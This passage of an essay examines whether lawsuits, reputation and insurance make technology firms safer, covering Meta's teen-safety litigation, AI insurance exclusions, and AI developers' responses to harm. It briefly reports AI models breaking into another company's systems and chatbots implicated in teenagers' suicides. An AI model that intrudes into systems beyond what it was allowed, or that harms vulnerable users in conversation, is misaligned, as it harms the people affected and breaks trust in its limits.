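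The protection had exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright, and regulators could still fine companies for privacy violations. But until about 2021, social media companies had valuable reputations and little reason to fear lawsuits over injuries. Their behaviour in those years is a good test of how much concern for reputation restrains companies when they face little liability.

### Two products that legal risk changed

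Lawyers eventually avoided Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of the posts on it, but early attempts failed. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send about 1,100 men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was a defective product, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2019 because the harm came from what the former boyfriend had posted.

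A case against Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, turned out differently. In 2013 Snapchat introduced a filter that showed a user's speed on a photo or video. Some users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 mph. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at about 113 mph, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Two of the families sued Snap.

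In May 2021 a federal appeals court ruled in *Lemmon v. Snap* that Section 230 did not bar the suit. Snap had made the filter itself, and it could have removed the danger without changing or deleting anything a user had posted. Snap withdrew the filter the next month.

The timing suggests the ruling mattered, but Snap gave up very little. The company said few people still used the filter and that it had already disabled the feature at driving speeds. Journalists and petitioners had warned about the filter before the Wisconsin crash, and an earlier crash in Georgia had led to another lawsuit. For much of that time, Snap's only response was a warning not to use the app while driving.

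Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, reacted much faster. On 21 March 2018 the US Senate passed a bill that removed Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Within two days, before the president had signed the bill, Craigslist closed its American personal ads. It said it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Most people who used the personal ads were not selling sex or trafficking anyone. Closing the ads cost Craigslist little or no revenue.

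It is much less clear that the closure made anyone safer. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, two weeks later, so Craigslist's effect is hard to isolate. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the trade had moved partly to sites based abroad, where police found it harder to gather evidence, and that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. In a 2020 survey by the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling, about a third of those who worked online reported more violence from clients since the law, but the group opposed the law and its sample was small and self-selected.

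In an early version of their paper, Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp estimated that the arrival of an earlier Craigslist section for erotic services in a city reduced murders of women by 10% to 17%, perhaps because sex workers could screen clients online instead of meeting them on the street. An effect that large is hard to believe, since sex workers make up only a small share of murdered women. But there is no good evidence that closing the personal ads protected people, and there is some reason to fear that it endangered them.

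### What Meta knew about teenagers

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, owns both Facebook and Instagram. It employed many researchers to study how its products affected people, and nobody required it to. The public learned of the most worrying results much later:

| What Meta's researchers found | When | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls | 2019 | September 2021, through a leak |
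| People who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely | 2020 | November 2025, through a court filing |
| About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week | 2021 | November 2023, through a former employee |

Meta disputed what these results meant. It said the first result applied only to girls who already had body image issues, and that on most of the other problems in the survey, more girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. It said it had stopped the 2020 study because people who expected to feel better without Facebook did feel better. These are reasonable criticisms of surveys and of experiments whose participants know what is being tested, but they are also reasons to do better studies, which Meta had the data and money to do.

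Most of Meta's protections for teenagers came just after public pressure, or just before an official hearing:

| What Meta did | When | What was happening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made new accounts of under-16s private by default | July 2021 | A British code on children's privacy was about to take full effect |
| Paused its plan for an Instagram for under-13s | September 2021 | The press had published the leaked research two weeks earlier |
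| Introduced reminders to take a break | December 2021 | The head of Instagram testified to the Senate the next day |
| Hid more posts about self-harm from teenagers | January 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified three weeks later |
| Introduced Teen Accounts, with more privacy and limits on messages | September 2024 | Dozens of states had sued 11 months earlier |

Meta's 2021 pause is the best example of restraint before harm, because the children's version had not launched and so had not injured anyone. Forty-four state attorneys general had asked Meta to drop the plan in May, but it paused only after the leak. Meta probably acted to protect its reputation, although it took a scandal about an existing product to stop the new one.

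Regulation seems to explain more of the changes. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017, with the most, 42, in 2021. Wood had helped to run the British regulator that wrote the children's code. The leak also happened in 2021, but several companies announced changes that summer, after the code's deadline was known and before the leaked research appeared.

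Meta had considered some of these protections years earlier. According to a court filing by people suing the company, staff recommended in 2019 that it make all teenagers' accounts private by default, and its growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta did not make this change for all teenagers until 2024. Opposing lawyers wrote the filing and chose which documents to quote, but a loss of users could outweigh a vague risk to a company's reputation.

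Press pressure can also favour protections that look good. Instagram began testing hidden "like" counts in 2019. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the tests had not made users feel noticeably better, but that staff had nonetheless told Zuckerberg that parents and journalists would welcome the change. In 2025 a group of researchers and campaigners, including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully as advertised. Meta called their report misleading.

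### Investors minded slow growth more than scandal

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. Facebook's shares fell by about 18% in less than two weeks but recovered by mid-May. The company's revenue grew by 37% that year.

The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5bn in 2019 for breaking earlier promises about privacy. The fine was about 9% of Facebook's revenue from the previous year, but its shares rose by 1.8% on the day the press first reported the amount. Investors already expected the fine, and Facebook had set aside $3bn three months earlier, so the rise means only that the news was no worse than investors had feared.

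Facebook's shares fell much further in July 2018, losing 19% in a day after the company warned that costs would rise and growth would slow, partly because it was giving users more choice over their privacy. Investors give managers little reason to be careful if they punish a company more for the cost of a precaution than for the scandal that prompted it.

The financial effect of the 2021 leak is harder to isolate. Facebook's shares fell by about 13% in the three weeks after the first article about Instagram and teenage girls, but in those weeks the company also had a long outage and warned that Apple's new privacy rules were hurting its advertising business. Revenue for the year again grew by 37%.

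Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, not teenagers. In July 2020 more than 1,000 of them joined a boycott over hate speech, but the company had about nine million others, and its revenue that quarter was 22% higher than a year before.

A pizza parlour is careful about food poisoning because its customers can leave. Zuckerberg made the same argument about teenagers and Instagram to a Los Angeles jury in 2026, asking why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience, as Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports. The argument fails if the product is habit-forming, because people may then keep using it even though it makes them feel worse. The jury had to decide whether that was the case.

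### Two verdicts in two days

The 20-year-old woman who brought the Los Angeles case, known as Kaley, testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven, and that she later developed depression and a distorted view of her body. Her lawyers sued over features the companies had designed themselves, rather than over anything she had seen on the platforms. They blamed endless scrolling, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters.

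On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded Kaley $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The jurors voted 10 to 2, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375m the day before, in a case about deception. According to MLex, a legal news service, the state argued that Meta had assured the public its platforms were safe for teenagers while keeping contrary research secret, and that it had not fully disclosed the risk of sexual exploitation. The jury found 75,000 violations, and New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each.

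Neither sum matters much to Meta, which had $201bn of revenue in 2025. But if it had to pay $4.2m, the amount it owes Kaley, in each of about 2,000 similar cases then pending, the total would be $8.4bn, or about two weeks' revenue. Many of those cases are probably weaker than hers, since lawyers tend to want a strong case to go first.

Both companies appealed after the trial judge rejected their objections in June, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). Higher courts may decide that features like endless scrolling are ways of publishing users' posts, in which case Section 230 would protect the companies. Judges already disagree about this. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, let claims over weak parental controls and age checks proceed but ruled that Section 230 barred claims that a platform was defective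 for lacking time limits.

### Does social media cause the harm?

Meta mainly argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app. In Kaley's case, the companies pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never listed social media as a cause of her problems. The jury had to decide whether social media was a substantial factor, not whether it was the only cause.

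Scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers in general. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in teenagers' well-being. Their measure included television and computer games, however, and a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm to a minority. Teenagers who use social media moderately report higher well-being than those who don't use it, according to Scientific American (2026), though children with no access may differ in other ways. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

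Experiments and natural experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and they tend to find some harm. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health got worse when Facebook arrived, by roughly a fifth as much as when someone loses a job. But the students were adults, and Facebook then had neither endless scrolling nor a feed chosen by an algorithm.

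There is even less evidence about individual features, which the lawsuits target. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) that the evidence for each feature tested alone will be weaker because the features do harm in combination. Social media probably harms some teenagers seriously, but a court has no reliable way to tell which ones. This matters for deterrence because a court may make a careful company pay for depression it did not cause, or let a careless one avoid paying for depression it caused.

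### The settlements of late 2026

Meta's legal risk grew quickly after March. In August the judge in New Mexico, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category that usually covers things like pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567m, mostly for treating young people, and to limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month. He did not restrict endless scrolling or automatic play, because Meta's rivals use them too and he thought restricting only Meta would be unfair. Meta said it would appeal.

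On 18 August a trial began in Oakland, California, in a case that 29 states had filed against Meta in 2023. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta had told the court penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this very unlikely. Eight days after the trial began, Meta settled with 47 states. It did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed to pay up to $17bn over ten years and to make changes it had resisted for years.

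The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the design changes Meta agreed to make. Teenagers will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and neither app will work for them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta will also mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, and Meta has six months to make most of the changes, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

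Meta had begun some of the changes the previous year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the trial can't explain all of them. But the daily limit is much stricter than anything Meta had done under pressure from the press. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer, who runs the campaign group Common Sense Media, called the deal "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". He is probably right that the money produced the settlement. But the settlement came seven years after Meta's own researchers had warned about harm to teenage girls, and by then many of those girls were adults.

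Meta can easily afford the payments, which Rossini (2026), in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, estimates will take about 1% of its revenue over the decade. It may lose more money if teenagers spend less time on its platforms, particularly if they spend that time on TikTok instead. About 30% of the settlement money therefore depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. If they adopt the limits, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour.

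This responds to a problem in economists' models of racing, where each company would accept a restriction if its rivals did too. But it gives the states a financial reason to impose on other companies the rules that suited Meta. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the payment a bounty and found no precedent for it. A month later, TikTok agreed to similar limits for teenagers in a deal with Alabama. It will pay $116.2m at first and another $183.8m if enough other states settle with it.

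No other individual's case had reached a verdict by early November. A Los Angeles jury was due to hear two more teenagers' claims in the autumn. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers, and that Snap did so on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. The first school district chosen for trial also settled. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that thousands of cases remain.

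In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn for misleading Facebook users about their privacy, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The state's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). Meta's shares rose 2% after the announcement. The penalty was smaller than the $35bn or more that the state had requested, and investors may have expected Meta to win its appeal or been looking ahead to the results it was about to publish.

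*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) points out that Meta had paid only $459m that summer to resolve cases from 46 other states. One state with less than 1% of the country's population won more than 50 times as much as those 46 together. Penalties this unpredictable may frighten companies, but engineers can't use them to work out how much a particular precaution is worth.

### When it is safer not to know

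Meta's research badly damaged its case in court. Kaley's lawyers showed jurors an internal document about winning teenagers, which advised that "we must bring them in as tweens". They also showed a memo noting that 11-year-olds were especially likely to keep returning to Instagram, which does not allow users under 13. Meta would not have had that memo if it had never studied its young users.

Wendy Wagner described this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims of a chemical usually have to prove that it can cause their illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, and if it doesn't, there may be no evidence. Research that finds a danger helps victims sue, so the manufacturer may be better off not doing the research.

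Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new feature will do $1bn of harm to its users. A company can find out with a study that costs nothing, and can fix the feature for $150m if the study finds harm. Without a study, victims will struggle to prove anything and the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm:

not studying: 30% × 10% × $1bn = $30m

studying: 30% × $150m = $45m

The second figure assumes that a company that found harm would fix the feature, because victims could otherwise use the study to win most of the $1bn. The company saves $15m by skipping the study, although the study would leave society $255m better off. Wagner proposed that courts presume a product caused the harm if its manufacturer had not done basic safety tests. If that made the company expect to pay for 60% of the harm instead of 10%, skipping the study would cost it $180m, so it would run the study.

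A company that did not know about a danger can still be negligent if it should have known, and courts have long expected manufacturers to test their products. But in California a jury can award punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which are hard to prove against a company that did not know of the danger. Half of Kaley's award was punitive. New Mexico's case also relied on the difference between what Meta knew and what it told the public. Meta could have avoided that difference either by publishing its research or by not doing it.

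Zuckerberg seems to have found the second course attractive. The day after the 2021 article about teenage girls, he wrote in an email, later made public through the New Mexico case, that recent events had made him consider changing Meta's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had worked well for it. Meta did not stop its research, and some of the executives who replied argued for continuing it. He was reacting to bad publicity, not to a lawsuit, so concern about reputation can discourage research too.

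Current and former employees say Meta restricted research after the leak. In September 2025 they gave Congress documents about studies of children using its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that lawyers screened, changed and sometimes blocked research on sensitive subjects. They also alleged that lawyers advised researchers to involve a lawyer so that attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice secret, would cover their findings. One researcher said a manager ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his little brother in virtual reality.

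Meta replied that the employees had strung together a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies shows that Meta did not abandon research, but lawyers could still have kept it away from the most damaging questions.

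In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold certain documents, because its lawyers appeared to have advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. If other courts follow the ruling, it will become riskier for companies to use privilege to hide research, though no riskier to skip the research altogether.

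Cruise got into trouble for not disclosing what its staff already knew about a crash. A company can avoid that risk by never investigating, but then its regulators and customers learn even less. One remedy is to let outsiders do the research. The August settlement requires Meta to set up an independent research foundation, though Rossini asks how the foundation will avoid Meta's influence. She also notes that the settlement ended the trial before all the evidence about Meta's research, and about what its lawyers did with it, had come out.

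## Do insurers make firms safer before a loss?

Meta had reasons to avoid learning how its products might hurt people, but a liability insurer, which pays a company's damages in return for a yearly premium, loses money if it overlooks a danger. It can inspect the company before selling a policy, charge careful customers less, require particular precautions or refuse to sell. The company must also pay its premium this year, even though a lawsuit may be many years away. Insurers are therefore well placed to make a company careful before it hurts anyone.

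But insurance also creates moral hazard, just as manufacturers' liability led plane owners to take less care. *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) describes how liability insurance helps victims get paid but can make policyholders less careful.

### How a premium can reward a test

Consider again the robot company that can spend $30m on a test to cut the chance of a $1bn disaster from 10% to 2%. Suppose it buys insurance for the full $1bn, and ignore the insurer's own costs and profit. The company's decision depends on how the insurer sets the premium:

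| | Cost if the company tests | Cost if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same premium for everyone | $30m test + $100m premium = $130m | $100m premium |
| Premium based on the risk | $30m test + $20m premium = $50m | $100m premium |

If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the company skips the test. If the premium is based on risk, the company runs the test and saves $50m. An insurer that can't tell whether the company has tested could make it pay the first $400m of any loss. The test would then save the company $32m in expected damages, just enough to justify the cost.

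A company with only $300m in assets would not test just to protect those assets, but a premium based on the risk would give it a reason to. However, it would rather not buy the policy, because without insurance or a test it expects to lose $30m, which is less than the $50m it would pay for both. Insurers can make such a company careful only if its customers, its lenders or the law require it to have cover.

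### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers could outperform government at encouraging safe behaviour. Insurers collect detailed information about accidents and have a financial reason to use it well. Government regulators are not paid for performance, according to a Cato Institute summary of the article. Most people buying a house, for example, can't judge how well it would withstand a fire or a storm. Insurers know more about these risks and give discounts for smoke detectors and sprinklers.

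Insurers have also set standards for whole industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most states and cities have adopted model codes from it or a similar private body, according to a report by the think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Car insurers tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal regulator did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

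Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical. They argue that most of what insurers do to encourage care only limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. If the robot company tests because it must pay the first $400m, it is responding to the part of the loss that it has not insured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses their objections and explains that competition also discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium.

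Avraham and Porat (2023) go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*. They argue that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping the world risky, because nobody would buy insurance if accidents disappeared. This objection is weaker because an insurer that has already sold a policy still gains from every claim it prevents.

A more serious problem is that an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers helped firms hire lawyers who buried damaging information, so insurance can make concealment worse. The insurers competed mainly on price and coverage, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks.

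### Who supervises the directors?

Insurers could have counteracted the extra risks that directors took when insured against shareholder lawsuits, either by charging reckless companies more or by supervising them. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe six further studies that looked for such an effect. Premiums reflected the risk of a lawsuit, but it was unclear whether higher premiums made directors more cautious. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the industry and concluded that these insurers do not monitor how companies behave.

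This may be partly because managers help choose the insurer that would supervise them, and they have little reason to pick a strict one, since shareholders bear most of the cost of a higher premium. The same problem could arise when a company insures a risky new technology, because the executives who want to launch it may also choose the insurer that examines it.

### When insurers did prevent accidents

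Some of the best evidence that insurers can improve safety comes from underground fuel tanks. Leaking tanks at petrol stations can contaminate drinking water, and US law requires their owners to show that they can pay for a clean-up. Many states set up funds that charged careful and careless owners about the same. In the mid-1990s Michigan's fund stopped taking new claims, so owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for older and riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that this switch reduced costly leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

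Insurers could do this because leaks were common enough for them to learn which tanks were dangerous, and they could easily check a tank's age and construction. Owners also needed cover every year, so replacing a dangerous tank saved them money each time they renewed.

However, the study compared two kinds of insurance. It shows that basing premiums on risk can reduce the moral hazard created by flat premiums, but it doesn't show that insured owners were more careful than they would have been if they had to pay for leaks themselves. A study of American drivers has the same limitation. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became about 30% safer, but they would have had insurance anyway.

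*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from several studies that insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but can increase small, frequent pollution. One reason is that insurers pay much more attention to a customer who could cost them over $100m. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so he has a stake in the idea that insurers make companies safer. But he also gives many examples of insurers failing to do so.

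### What insurers have asked of self-driving cars

California requires a company to show that it can pay $5m in damages before it tests self-driving cars on public roads. The company can buy insurance, post a bond or prove that it has the money itself, so it doesn't need an insurer to approve its software. The sum is also small, since Cruise reportedly paid more than that to a single pedestrian dragged by one of its taxis.

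Companies rarely publish their insurance contracts, and there is little public evidence that an insurer has made a self-driving fleet delay a launch or add a safeguard. Insurers have mostly put pressure on the industry in public. In 2020 British insurers and their research centre, Thatcham Research, told the government that a proposed motorway lane-keeping system was not safe enough to count as automated, partly because it couldn't change lanes to avoid an obstacle, but the government decided the next year that such systems could count as self-driving. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems in 2024, including how well they kept drivers attentive, and found 11 poor, including Tesla's.

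Insurers are now getting the data they would need to price these risks. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. But Waymo had to put its cars on the road before anyone could collect this data, and the data is little help in deciding whether a new company's first cars are safe enough to launch.

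### Insurers retreat from AI

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may be covering harm from it without having charged for the risk. They are now trying to change this. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage under a business's general liability policy for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI.

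Verisk defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", according to the Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition clearly includes chatbots, but it's less clear whether a command to steer a car is a "response". The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, meant for policies such as those that protect directors.

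CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April. Approval allows insurers to use the exclusions but does not require them to. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers renewed their policies, and that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for a higher premium.

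On 10 July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. So insurers had recognised the danger early, but they prepared to withdraw cover instead of asking for precautions.

Withdrawing cover can still make companies more careful. A rich company that loses its insurance has to pay for any harm itself, which removes the moral hazard that insurance creates. But a company with few assets may ignore most of the risk, and its victims may get nothing.

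The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a handful of developers sell the most advanced models. Customers without insurance may therefore have little power to demand safer models or better terms.

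### Specialist cover and its standards

A few insurers do sell cover for AI and attach conditions to it. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI performs worse, so Munich Re has a reason to evaluate the system before selling the policy. Beazley asks customers how they manage AI risks before covering them. AIUC, Trout's employer, has developed a standard, AIUC-1, that requires independent testing of AI agents, and has insured the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

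This is much closer to what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind, but nobody yet has enough claims data to show that customers who meet these standards cause less harm. AIUC profits when more companies adopt its standard, so it has a reason not to make certification too difficult. But it loses money if it insures dangerous agents.

The amounts are small compared with what AI companies might owe:

| | Amount |
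| --- | --- |
| Largest policy from Armilla, a specialist AI insurer | $25m |
| Largest policy from AIUC | $50m |
| Verdict against Tesla over the Key Largo crash | $243m |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | Up to $300m |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books | $1.5bn |
| Most that any company can buy from commercial insurers, by Trout's estimate | Under $20bn |
| US economic losses over five years in a Lloyd's cyberattack scenario | $1.1 trillion |

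The last figure is about as large as all the spare capital of US property and liability insurers. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Insurance against cyberattacks typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the maximum payout a year. Trout expects that insurers would probably refuse to cover more than about $500m.

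Insurers are especially worried that one faulty AI model could harm thousands of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10m in a year. It expects to pay an average of $100m a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $200m in a year. But if all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10bn in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money to be able to cover its claims.

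OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through subsidiaries, as Microsoft, Meta and Google already do for some risks. This can save money, but a subsidiary is unlikely to refuse cover when its parent wants to launch something dangerous.

### The lessons of nuclear insurance

Nuclear power also began with risks that private insurers would not fully cover. In 1957 they offered at most $60m per plant. The Price-Anderson Act added $500m of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560m. The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each plant's owner now buys about $500m of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16bn.

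American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges less for those it considers safer. It has few customers and no competitors for this cover, so it can invest in safety without rivals benefiting. Reactor owners also have a reason to watch one another, because each may have to pay for another's accident. But they set up their own inspection body only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The government also regulates the plants strictly, so it is hard to tell how much safer the insurer has made them.

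The cap made nuclear power insurable, but owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant, which had no such cap, has paid at least $70bn in compensation since the 2011 disaster, with government support. The American system would have covered less than a quarter of that. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little damage, because a company facing a bill that large is already taking most of the precautions it can. That may be true of a company that would owe billions, but under a low cap, a company would have as little to lose by taking large risks as one with few assets.

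CSIS points out that AI is harder to insure this way. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into countless products and services. A faulty model could cause losses everywhere it is used at the same time, unlike a reactor accident, which happens at one site.

Insurers can reward a developer for making its model safer only if they can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. Only a few developers make the most advanced models, so an insurer could in principle inspect those models much as American Nuclear Insurers inspects power plants, but most of the people who understand them work for the developers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate the most advanced models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them.

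## Have lawsuits and scandals restrained AI developers so far?

Because insurers can't yet judge the most advanced models, the companies that build them face pressure mainly from customers, investors, employees and the courts. The best early example of this pressure restraining a developer is Google, which had one of the world's most capable chatbots well before ChatGPT existed and chose not to release it.

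### Google waited until a rival launched

In May 2021, Google announced LaMDA, a language model that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. More than a year later, people outside the company could try it only in an app that limited them to a few structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

OpenAI, then much smaller than Google, released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. At a Google staff meeting soon afterwards, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Meta had run into that risk two weeks before ChatGPT's release, when it took down Galactica,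 a model for scientists, after three days of ridicule over its convincing nonsense.

Google's delay meets all three conditions for safety produced by fear. LaMDA had not injured anyone, no regulator had told Google to wait, and its executives gave their reputation as the reason. They were talking to worried employees, so they had some incentive to make the delay sound prudent, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might also have cost Google advertising revenue. But the executives had been cautious before they needed an excuse. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that they had refused to release an earlier chatbot because it fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness.

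The caution ended quickly. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to some of the public 43 days later. In January 2023 the *New York Times* described an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't ready.

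Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that by March the head of Bard was assuring staff that the chatbot was "not search". That separated Bard from the product whose reputation Google most wanted to protect, but in 2024 Google put AI-written answers at the top of its search results. One recommended adding glue to pizza. Liz Reid, the head of search, told employees that Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

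Google had as much reputation to lose in 2023 as in 2022, but in 2023 it stood to lose more by waiting. Similarly, the robot company in the earlier example stops testing once a rival might launch first.

Google's caution had also failed to keep this kind of product from the public. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the engineers behind the chatbot Google refused to release, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. Shazeer later said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

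### Two teenagers' deaths

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, grew attached to one over several months and died by suicide in February 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of discussing it with ChatGPT. Both families sued, and both companies announced safety measures on the day they did:

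| | Character.AI | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit, and first announcement of changes | 22 October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Tools for parents | March 2025 | September 2025 |
| Strongest measure | Stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, November 2025 | Began estimating users' ages to restrict what minors see, January 2026 |

These companies reacted much faster than Tesla or Meta. OpenAI introduced parental controls five weeks after the Raines sued, before any judge had ruled. The publicity around each suit probably mattered more than the damages the company might owe.

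Character.AI's strongest measure had several possible causes. Other families had sued by then, and a judge had let the Setzer case proceed. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and announced the change a day after US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The change cost the company little revenue, since fewer than a tenth of its users said they were under 18.

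Each company acted only after harm had occurred. But OpenAI could have learned from Character.AI. When Adam Raine died, the Setzer suit was almost six months old and Character.AI had already given parents a way to see how their children used it, while OpenAI had no such controls. OpenAI may have thought that a general assistant was a different product from a companion, which would fit Galasso and Luo's finding that lawsuits over one type of medical device did not slow down makers of other types.

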